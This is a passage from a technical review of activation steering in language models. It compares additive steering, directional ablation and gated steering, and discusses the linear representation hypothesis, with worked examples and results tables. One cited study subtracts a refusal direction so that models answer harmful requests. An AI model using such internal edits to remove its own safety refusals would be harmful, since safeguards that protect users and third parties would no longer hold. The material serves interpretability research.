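where γ is a fixed slope for each unit. A unit with a negative slope works against the important neurons. As their signal weakens, so does its opposition, which looks like repair. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. The experiment covers one task and one answer token, and the researchers chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth,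 so the share of opposing units may differ elsewhere.

Ablation and addition can both be expressed as doses on this scale. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which moves it past the partner's value, and a dose of 1.5 on the false statement, which strengthens the normal signal. Subtracting 2 from both values is a dose of 0 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

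A fixed opposing unit offsets both operators equally. If a neuron contributes 4λ to the verdict and an opposing unit contributes −λ, the total is 3λ. Lowering λ from 1 to 0 with either operator then reduces the total by 3 instead of 4. If self-repair works this way, it alone gives addition no advantage. But Ahmad and colleagues found that the response levelled off beyond λ = −1. A strong addition can push past that point with little further opposition, whereas the strength of ablation can't be increased.

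### Whether steering recreates a natural state

An added vector might work by putting the model into the state it would naturally have when it shows the behaviour. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where this is close to true. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the current state of a system after each of a series of moves. At the token recording the current state, they added the average difference between that state and another one, restricted to 16 directions, without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits along random directions. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. An addition of natural size can therefore replace a value that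 the model goes on to use.

They then tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads while the model does a task. The test prompts contained ten worked examples of the task with the answers shuffled, so they no longer demonstrated it. The researchers edited only the last token and measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

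For comparison, they ran each model on the same prompts with correct examples and copied the last token's hidden state into the shuffled run. Doing this at every layer from the steering layer upwards gave the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models. The table gives the other effects as fractions of the effect of copying at all these layers.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish translation |
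| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural state, all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Natural state, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Random direction, full strength | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural length" means the distance between the hidden states for the shuffled and correct prompts. At full strength, the function vector was 77 times this length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. It therefore doesn't work by recreating the model's natural state at that layer.

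The natural-length edit may have failed only because it was small. In Qwen, making the vector 77 times as long made its effect about 75 times as large. In Llama, making it 26 times as long made the effect about 50 times as large. These ratios are rough because the natural-length effects are hard to distinguish from zero.

The transplant may also have failed because the natural state didn't yet contain the output of the attention heads that supply the function vectors. Those heads are in later layers than the ones where the vectors were added, layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama. A mean-difference vector may behave differently because it usually comes from the same layer as the edit. Che and Li's swap of natural components did work at a single layer in Llama 3.1 8B.

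Whether the direction mattered depended on the model. In Llama, Shih and colleagues tried four other directions at full strength, and none had much positive effect. In Qwen, a function vector from a different task had an effect of 0.665, larger than the correct vector's.

Adding each vector and subtracting it again at a later layer removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases, unless the subtraction came late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The early layers evidently don't convert the vector into a lasting representation of the task, so the vector has to stay in the hidden state.

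### How attention carries an added vector

An attention head combines information from different tokens. It computes a weight and a value vector for each token, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. An edit can therefore change which tokens a head attends to, or what it copies from them.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) separated these effects for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added a mean-difference vector at every token to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones. They then repeated the steering with part of its effect blocked.

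| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering success, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Changes to attention patterns | 8.8 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on the other (MLP) blocks | 45.2 |

The losses overlap, so they don't add up to 100. Steering worked mainly by changing what the heads copied.

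Part of this follows from how attention combines value vectors. If we ignore normalization, adding αu to every token changes every value vector by the same amount. The attention weights sum to 1, so the head's output also changes by that amount, whatever its attention pattern.

Ablation removes each token's own component along u, so its effect on a head depends on the head's attention weights. Suppose two tokens have components of 6 and 0. A head that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 copies a component of 5.4, and ablation removes all of it. A head with the opposite weights copies, and loses, only 0.6. Subtracting 3 from both tokens lowers what each head copies by 3. The two operators can therefore change individual heads by very different amounts even when the average shift over tokens is the same. Cheng and colleagues tested only additions, so how ablation spreads through attention remains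 unmeasured.

They also looked for the smallest set of connections between components that could carry the effect. About 10% of the connections above the steering layer recovered 85% of it. In Gemma and Llama, they compared the mean difference with vectors from two training methods. The three vectors acted through largely the same connections, with an overlap of about 90% or more, although their cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Adding quite different vectors can evidently affect the model through the same connections. Ablation may be more sensitive to the choice of direction, because the components of the hidden state along two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.10 are almost unrelated. The study covers one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

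### Dormant pathways

An edit can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The third coordinate carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning it never affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

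The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates. Makelov and colleagues replace a state's component along v with its value from another input, as in Che and Li's swaps. Replacing the component for x = 1 with the one for x = 5 changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The information came from the disconnected coordinate and reached the output through the dormant one, although the unedited network uses neither.

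The table shows how this affects addition and ablation in the same network. It gives the output for x = 5, which is 5 without an edit.

| Direction | Output after ablation | Output after adding 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First coordinate (disconnected) | 5 | 5 |
| Second coordinate (dormant) | 5 | 7 |
| Third coordinate (carries the signal) | 0 | 6 |
| v, the combination | 0 | 6.41 |

Addition works along the dormant coordinate, but ablation does nothing there because the coordinate is already zero. Both operators work along v, but their effects are misleading about how the network normally operates. Ablation subtracts (2.5, 2.5, 0) from (5, 0, 5), which pushes the dormant coordinate to −2.5 and cancels the signal in the third coordinate. A successful ablation therefore doesn't prove that the unedited model used the direction.

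Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They optimised a direction inside an MLP block to make the model favour the wrong name. Swapping the activations' component along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore. Replacing all of the block's internal activations slightly strengthened the correct answer, so the block as a whole wasn't carrying the information.

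They obtained better results for a direction in the hidden state after the same layer. Its effect was 140.7%, or 127.5% after removing the part that does not affect the relevant attention heads. They argue that such directions are less prone to the problem, because everything the model has computed at a token passes through its hidden state and every direction there affects at least one later layer. But Shafran and Geva found that the output is insensitive to most dimensions, which suggests that nearly disconnected directions may still be common.

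In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". Natural hidden states also vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction can easily have a disconnected part. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the third coordinate of the small network, the one that carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject this direction.

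That calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, it keeps the full effect, but so does the rescaled remainder of v. Both directions pass the rescaled test because this network has one output number, which depends on only one direction in the hidden state, so the test can't settle the argument.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Swapping along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one component can matter even if editing it alone doesn't change the answer. Both sides would agree that the edit uses structure in the network, but they disagree about whether that structure helps explain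 the unedited model.

### Redundancy and strength at equal KL

Redundant copies of a feature limit the effect of ablation, but addition can compensate for them with a stronger vector. Suppose a model holds four copies of a feature, each with a component of 1, and the log-odds of a behaviour are the sum of the four components minus 2. The log-odds are then 2, and the model shows the behaviour 88.1% of the time.

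| Edit along one copy | New component | Behaviour rate | KL, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 88.1% | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 73.1% | 0.067 |
| Subtracting 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 0.067 |
| Subtracting 4 | −3 | 11.9% | 1.523 |

Subtracting 4 from one copy suppresses the behaviour as much as ablating all four, but it pushes that copy to a value it never has naturally. It also causes 23 times as much KL divergence as ablating one copy. If the subtraction is limited to the KL divergence caused by ablating one copy, it shrinks to 1 and the two edits are identical.

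Redundancy and strength can therefore explain why addition beats ablation when researchers tune addition's coefficient freely. In this simple case they should produce no difference at equal KL, because the copies that preserve the behaviour under ablation also preserve the output distribution. Self-repair should produce no difference either, since KL measured at the output already includes any compensation. A difference could remain if the ablated copy also affected unrelated tokens, because ablation would then increase KL without changing the behaviour much, but subtraction along the same direction would do the same. The operators would still differ wherever the component varies between prompts or tokens.

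No one has tested any of these accounts at equal KL. *Refit the Probe* matches the number of directions it removes, Shih and colleagues match the length of the vectors, and Ahmad and colleagues set the strength of the intervention relative to the natural difference between two prompts. Cheng and colleagues keep the vector fixed and block its routes through the network. If subtraction still suppressed a behaviour more than ablation did at equal KL on prompts that elicit the behaviour, the larger coefficients available to subtraction couldn't fully explain the difference.

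## Experiments with gated steering

Plain addition disturbs even text where the behaviour would never have appeared. Gated steering is meant to leave that text alone. Its coefficient varies with the input, as it does in ablation. Several studies have compared gated steering with plain addition.

### How a gate decides

CAST, the method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, makes one decision for a whole prompt. It compares the hidden state h at one layer with a condition vector c, computed from example prompts of the kind to catch. Its gate is

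g(h) = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

where proj_c h is the projection of h onto c, and sim is cosine similarity. Apart from a tanh function that the implementation applies to the projection, this similarity is just the size of the cosine between h and c. If the gate opens, CAST adds a separate behaviour vector at every token from then on. A grid search chooses the threshold, the layer, and whether the gate opens above or below θ. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%.

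Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, scale the push separately at each token. Their gate, DSAS, is a logistic probe:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train a gate, g(h), to tell 32 sentences with the unwanted behaviour from 32 neutral ones. They train it on each sentence's average hidden state because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence undesirable. The edited state is (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h), where T can be any steering operator. If T is addition, this is gated addition. If T were directional ablation, it would be h → h − g(h)(u·h)u, a weak ablation whose strength depends on the token. They tested two forms of addition and an affine map, but not ablation.

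Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each coordinate of the hidden state:

h → h + α g(h)(m ⊙ v)

Here v is the steering vector, g is the CAST or DSAS gate, m is a list of 0s and 1s, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate gets a 1 only if it passes two tests:

- The separability test requires its AUROC for telling wanted from unwanted examples to differ from 0.5 by more than seven standard deviations of the value expected by chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC must be above 0.61 or below 0.39.
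- The posterior test fits a normal distribution to the coordinate's values in each kind of example, and requires the current value to be more likely under the unwanted kind. If a coordinate averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spreads, it passes when its value is above 1.

Masking changes the direction of the push as well as its size. If v = (3, 4) and the mask zeroes the second coordinate, the push is along (3, 0). The separability mask stays the same throughout generation, so using it amounts to choosing a different steering vector.

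A gate can also use the history of the generation. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, propose one gate without memory and one with it. The first, CFP, steers a token if its component along the desired direction is below a threshold. The second, CLABS, standardises that component to give s_t, compares it with a target s*, and keeps a running average of the error:

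e_t = s* − s_t

ē_t = (1 − β)ē_{t−1} + βe_t

p_t = p_0 + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

It then steers the token with probability p_t, kept between 0 and 1. The constants κ_p and κ_i control how strongly p_t responds to the current error and to the running average. If β = 0.2, a single token with an error of 1 raises the running average from 0 to 0.2, while five in a row raise it to 0.67. A sustained drift therefore raises p_t more than a brief dip does.

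### Ablation compared with a gate

Ablation resembles a gate because the size of its edit depends on the hidden state's component along u, z = u·h. In the earlier worked example, z was 4 on 10% of prompts and 0 on the rest. Additive steering that subtracts 4 from z only when z is above 2 makes exactly the same edit as ablation. Ablation's advantage on prompts with the feature therefore came from moving only those prompts, and an accurate gate gives addition the same advantage.

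Gated subtraction and ablation differ when the component takes more values. A gate between 0 and 1 can weaken the subtraction but not reverse it, so gated subtraction never raises a component, whereas ablation raises negative components to zero. Ablation also sets every positive component to zero, while subtracting 4 with the gate fully open turns components of 4 and 6 into 0 and 2.

Ablation must also measure and edit the state along the same direction. CAST tests the state against c and adds a different vector, which is useful because the direction that best detects a behaviour is usually not the one that changes it most. Like ablation, CFP tests the state along the direction it edits, but the vector it adds has a fixed size and sign.

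Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train a gate that includes both operators as special cases. They fix a mean-difference direction u at each layer and learn the coefficient

a(h) = w·h + b

The gate is plain addition when w = 0, directional ablation when w = −u and b = 0, and affine ablation to the value c when w = −u and b = c. Training could produce any of these, and comparing the learned w with −u would show how close the gate came to ablation. But the training favours addition because it penalises coefficients that differ from a fixed strength. The gates performed much worse without that penalty.

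### Toxicity within a fixed budget

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared gates on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. For each method they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by more than 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxicity that remained.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
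| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference, plain addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference, DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Probe direction, plain addition | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Probe direction, DSAS gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The DSAS gate improved on plain addition in every case. MERA, an earlier method by Hedström and colleagues, works somewhat like affine ablation, moving a hidden state relative to a classifier's boundary in proportion to its distance from that boundary. MERA left less toxicity than plain addition along a probe direction in all three models, and gated addition left less than MERA. This suggests that much of the benefit of a varying coefficient comes from leaving harmless text alone. The evidence is indirect because the comparison caps two measures of ability instead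 of matching KL, and the methods may differ in other settings.

Fereidouni and colleagues used the same kind of budget in Gemma 3 4B. DSAS alone reduced the toxicity rate from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding the separability test lowered it to 2.06%, adding the posterior test instead lowered it to 1.26%, and adding both lowered it to 0.48%. They describe the capability loss as matched across these results, but the budget only sets an upper limit on that loss. Perplexity was 15.76 with DSAS alone and 16.54 with both tests, so part of the gain may come from a more disruptive edit. This can't explain the whole gain, because adding only the posterior test reduced toxicity while perplexity fell to 15.29.

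In Qwen3 1.7B, the same combination reduced toxicity from 4.06% to 2.32%, but the posterior test alone reduced it further, to 1.86%. Across both models, two tasks and two token gates, the best result always used the posterior test.

### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

Steering without a gate can make a model abandon tasks it would otherwise complete. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, wanted models to recognise unsolvable mathematics problems instead of inventing answers. They trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and a "verbalization" probe to predict whether the model would call it unsolvable. They then steered along each probe's direction and a combination of the two, using 280 solvable and 280 unsolvable problems.

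Without steering, Qwen3 4B abstained on about 1% of the solvable problems. Strong ungated steering along the verbalization or combined direction raised this to roughly 60–80%. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. This greatly reduced abstention on solvable problems, but the model still abstained more often on unsolvable ones. Gating had the same benefit in Qwen3 30B.

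About 81% of the probe's training examples were unsolvable, which makes the threshold of 0.5 less cautious than it seems. Unless the training corrected for this imbalance, the probe would estimate about a 0.81 probability of unsolvability for a token with no evidence either way, and the gate would open. The gate would close only if the evidence favored solvability by more than 4.3 to 1. The probe also separated solvable from unsolvable examples only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.79 in the 4B model.

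In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering had no detectable effect on abstention with or without the gate. A gate can't help if the steering direction doesn't change the behaviour. All the directions came from probes, and such directions often steer poorly, so a mean-difference direction might have worked better in these two models.

Sadeghi and Becker set the pass criteria for their gate before testing it. They steered models towards answering "I don't know" on PopQA, the trivia questions used for the abstention results described earlier. The gate allowed steering only if a question's probe score was above the 90th percentile of scores for questions the model answered correctly. To pass, gated steering had to keep at least 80% of ungated steering's increase in "I don't know" responses where the model had been uncertain and wrong, and cause at most half as many where the model had been right.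 The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| Model | Right answers lost, ungated | Right answers lost, gated | Gain on uncertain errors, ungated | Gain, gated | Gain, ungated but weaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 44.4 | 28.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.0 | 0.8 | 30.1 | 25.2 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 15.0 |

Only Qwen passed. Llama kept just 65% of the gain and failed at every threshold between the 75th and 97.5th percentiles. Gemma kept 95% of the gain but still lost 80% as many answers as it did without gating. The 80% means little because it compares four lost answers with five, out of 644.

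The last column gives results for plain addition weakened until it loses as many right answers as the gated version. The gate did better in all three models, by 13 points in Qwen but only 4 in Llama and 2 in Gemma. A gate can therefore fail a demanding pass mark and still be better than weakening the addition. When Sadeghi and Becker replaced the probe with the entropy of the first answer token, a measure of the model's uncertainty, the gate passed in Llama and failed in the other two.

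Sadeghi and Becker compared gated and ungated steering at the same strength rather than at the same KL. On neutral text, the KL of gated steering mainly reflects how often the probe flags neutral sentences. If the gate never opened on neutral text, the KL would be zero at any strength. Ablation has the same problem when neutral text contains none of the feature.

### Equal numbers of steered tokens

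Eshraghi and colleagues matched gates differently, by having each one steer the same share of tokens. They also kept the steering direction and strength the same, so the gates differed only in which tokens they steered. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxicity or to induce fear or sadness.

CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour most in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. For the two emotions, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect by steering about half of the tokens.

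An equal token budget doesn't give equal KL. If we ignore an edit's effects on later tokens, the small-edit formula gives an average KL of about

½ α² × (share of tokens steered) × (average sensitivity of those tokens)

Two gates that steer the same share of tokens at the same strength produce equal KL only if the tokens they steer are equally sensitive. In a model with two possible outputs, sensitivity to a change in the logit is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0099 when P is 99%, so the same logit change causes about 25 times as much KL on the uncertain token.

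The side effects did differ. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token, its perplexity on ordinary instructions rose from 23.0 without steering to 41.2.

| Gate | 20% of tokens | 50% of tokens | 80% of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFP | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| CLABS | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| High uncertainty | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |

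Perplexity is only a rough stand-in for KL. The formula suggests that steering uncertain tokens should cause more KL than steering random ones, but the uncertainty gate had lower perplexity than the random gate. Still, if CFP and CLABS also caused less KL, they could steer more strongly at equal KL, and their lead would probably grow.

The benefit of memory is less clear than the benefit of choosing tokens well. CLABS's advantage in behaviour was largest at small budgets, but its perplexity differed from CFP's by less than the reported uncertainty.

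### What an average KL hides

The KL of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so very different edits can have the same average KL per token. In a 100-token response, for example, the average is 0.01 nats both for an edit that causes 0.01 nats at every token and for a gated edit that causes 1 nat at a single token and none elsewhere.

If two outputs start out equally likely, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats corresponds to raising the probability of one from 50% to 57%, and a divergence of 1 nat to raising it to 96.5%. If the model decides whether to refuse at a single token, the gated edit could make refusal almost certain by acting there, while the uniform edit would raise its probability by only 7 percentage points. If the behaviour is stylistic, such as slightly more formal word choice throughout, the uniform edit may have more effect.

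However, small changes can add up over a long response. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a token-by-token study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions, derives a bound for text generated by switching between two models. Each token comes from the first model where the two differ by at most ε nats, and from the second model elsewhere. The KL between this mixture and the second model is at most ε times the expected number of tokens from the first. With ε = 0.01 and 95 such tokens, the bound is 0.95 nats. Gating by the size of the difference therefore limits the total KL, but the many tokens below the threshold can still contribute a large part of it.

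An experiment with a gate should report the average KL, how often the gate opens, and the KL when it does. The same applies to ablation, whose coefficient may be large on only a few tokens.

### Distance from a prompted model

Gurgurov and colleagues instead used KL to measure how close each steered model came to one that had only been told what to do in its prompt. They tested learned gates on nine models, with directions for nine languages and 14 behaviours. To get output probabilities from intermediate layers, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits at those layers. The table gives the average KL over the last five layers, in nats, and the average difference in the component along u.

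| Distance from the prompted model | Unsteered | Constant strength | Gated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, one attribute | 9.14 | 7.64 | 5.23 |
| KL, several attributes | 10.59 | 9.02 | 5.98 |
| Component, one attribute | 11.87 | 12.45 | 8.06 |
| Component, several attributes | 8.86 | 10.63 | 4.42 |

The gated models were closest to the prompted model on every measure. Compared with no steering, constant steering moved the output distribution closer to the prompted model's, but moved the component along u further from its value in that model. This may be because constant steering overshoots on many tokens.

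These figures don't show which method changed the original model least. Suppose the unedited model gives the target answer a probability of 10%, and the prompted model gives it 90%. An edit that raises the probability to 85% has a KL of 0.01 nats from the prompted model but 1.40 nats from the unedited one. An edit that raises it to 50% is further from the prompted model, at 0.51 nats, but closer to the unedited one, at 0.37 nats. Closeness to a prompted model therefore measures how well an edit imitates the prompt, which can require a large shift from the original output.

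The knowledge tests are better evidence that gated steering has few side effects. In two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering. Steering one attribute lowered it to 68.1% with the gate and 62.3% at constant strength. Steering a language and a behaviour together lowered it to 63.9% with jointly trained gates and 41.6% at constant strength. Joint training was important because each gate acts on hidden states that the others have already changed. Across all nine models, the combined score for the target attributes and relevance was 82.5 with joint training and 64.8 with gates trained separately.

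### The cost of a wrong gate

A gate that wrongly stays closed leaves the behaviour in place, and one that wrongly opens disturbs harmless text. To see the effect of each error in the earlier worked example, suppose the gate misses 20% of the prompts with the feature, opens on 5% of those without it, and subtracts 4 whenever it opens.

| Edit | Behaviour rate, feature present | Average KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
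| Unedited | 88.1% | 0 |
| Ablation, or a perfect gate | 11.9% | 0.152 |
| Gate with errors | 27.2% | 0.138 |
| Plain subtraction of 2.02 | 49.4% | 0.152 |

The imperfect gate still does much better than plain subtraction. It fails mostly on the prompts it misses, where the behaviour rate stays at 88.1%. Raising the strength can't fix this, because the edit isn't applied to those prompts. Opening the gate on prompts where it should stay closed causes about 12% of the KL.

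CAST may have failed in this way on Gemma 2 2B, where it reduced toxicity only from 18.5% to 14.1%, while plain addition reduced it to 4.5%. With CAST, the model's perplexity and MMLU accuracy were almost identical to the unedited model's, which would make sense if the gate rarely opened. A soft gate like the one in DSAS fails less severely, because a probe that can't separate the two kinds of text gives values near 0.5 everywhere, which amounts to plain addition at about half strength.

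A gate may also become less accurate once steering begins. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the DSAS probes on unedited hidden states, but during steering the probes receive states that edits at earlier layers have already changed. If the probes score those states as less toxic, the later gates partly close. Training the gate and the edit together lets the gate learn from edited states. This gave broadly similar results, so the mismatch probably does little harm here.

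In CLABS, the feedback runs from one token to the next. If the gate responds too strongly, one steered token can overshoot the target and make the following decisions swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the process is stable for a range of settings, but only in a linear model of how the hidden state responds.

Even a low rate of false gate openings matters when the prompts that should open the gate are rare. With CAST, Qwen 1.5 Chat refused 90.7% of harmful prompts and 2.2% of harmless ones. If 1% of the prompts it received were harmful, about 71% of its refusals would be of harmless prompts.

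GAPS has a related weakness, because its posterior test treats toxic and non-toxic text as equally common. For the coordinate where toxic values average 2 and non-toxic values average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, the test opens on 16% of non-toxic values. If only 1% of text were toxic, using the correct proportions would raise the threshold from 1 to 3.3. The test would then open on only 0.05% of non-toxic values, but also on only about 10% of toxic values, down from 84%.

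## What the evidence says about the linear representation hypothesis

If models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, the same direction should work for both addition and ablation. A difference between the two operators may therefore be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, depending on which of several claims researchers mean by that name.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every feature a network uses is a direction, and in the weak version, some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, some recurrent networks store a token's position as a series of concentric shells. The weak version is almost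 impossible to refute, because even if one feature isn't a direction, others could be.

### Five claims that can fail separately

For a single concept, the hypothesis splits into five claims.

| Claim | Prediction | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | A linear probe detects the concept in new text | Only non-linear probes succeed |
| Writing | Adding a vector changes the concept in the output and little else | Every vector fails or disturbs other concepts as much |
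| Removal | Fixing the component at a neutral value stops the output from depending on the concept | The output still depends on the concept |
| Scale | The change in log-odds is proportional to the coefficient | The response bends or reverses within the natural range |
| One dimension | A single direction is enough | Reading or control needs a plane or a larger subspace |

The months of the year show that the one-dimension claim can fail on its own. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the months arranged in a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. If January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), then moving from January to April means adding (−1, 1), while moving from July to October means adding the opposite, (1, −1). No single vector can move every month forward by three, but a linear probe with two outputs can still read the month, and projecting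 out the plane removes it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) counts such a plane as a linear representation, so the months are evidence only against the one-dimension claim. The same may be true of instructed refusal, which several directions controlled better than one.

### Reading and writing directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives exact definitions of reading and writing at a model's last layer. The logit of a word y there is h·γ(y), where h is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the model's stored vector for y. The paper defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender.

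A concept W has a reading direction γ_W if the difference γ("queen") − γ("king") points the same way as the difference for every other pair of words that differ only in W. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are h·(γ("queen") − γ("king")), so they are proportional to h·γ_W, with a multiplier that can vary between pairs.

A writing direction λ_W changes the odds within gender pairs without changing the odds within pairs for any concept Z that can vary independently, such as language. This requires

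λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

The writing direction must therefore be orthogonal to the other concepts' reading directions, and it generally differs from its own concept's reading direction.

Park and colleagues connect reading and writing directions with a *causal inner product*. An inner product is a rule that determines lengths and angles, such as the ordinary dot product. They choose one that makes the reading directions of independent concepts orthogonal, and prove that it turns each reading direction into the matching writing direction. Many inner products meet their conditions, and in their experiments they use the simplest, which gives λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary.

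"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with a shared direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. After "Long live the", adding the steering direction for gender made "queen" the most likely next word and, as more of it was added, pushed "king" out of the top five. It did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

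The definitions don't include removal, but the theory implies a way to do it. The coefficient of λ_W can be any number, including one that depends on the hidden state, so the edit

h → h − (γ_W·h / γ_W·λ_W) λ_W

makes "king" and "queen" equally likely and leaves the odds for independent concepts alone. It measures the concept along the reading direction and moves the state along the writing direction, as LEACE does with a probe and a mean difference. Directional ablation uses one direction for both jobs.

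### Why ordinary lengths and angles can mislead

Suppose the hidden state is two-dimensional, the log-odds for gender are its dot product with (1, 0), and the log-odds for language are its dot product with (1, 1). The writing direction for gender must leave the log-odds for language unchanged, so it must be orthogonal to (1, 1). It is therefore (1, −1), which is at 45° to the reading direction, (1, 0).

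| Edit | New state | Gender log-odds | Language log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Add the reading direction | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Add the writing direction | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate the reading direction | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate the writing direction | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Measure along reading, move along writing | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

Adding the writing direction works perfectly, but ablating it removes only a quarter of the gender log-odds. Ablating the reading direction removes all of them but also disturbs language.

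These results also depend on the coordinates. If we keep the first coordinate and replace the second with the sum of the two, (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). The outputs stay the same if the model now reads gender along (1, 0) and language along (0, 1). The writing direction for gender is also (1, 0) in these coordinates, so ablating it gives (0, 3), which removes gender and leaves language unchanged. Adding the writing direction has the same effect in both coordinate systems, but ablating it does not.

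At the last layer, the training objective depends only on the output probabilities, so it is the same under all such descriptions. Yao and colleagues note that this affects the interpretation of the original refusal experiments, in which Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector at its full length but rescaled it to length 1 before projecting it out. Both edits worked, but they rely on different assumptions about the space, so the two results are not simply repeated evidence for the same claim.

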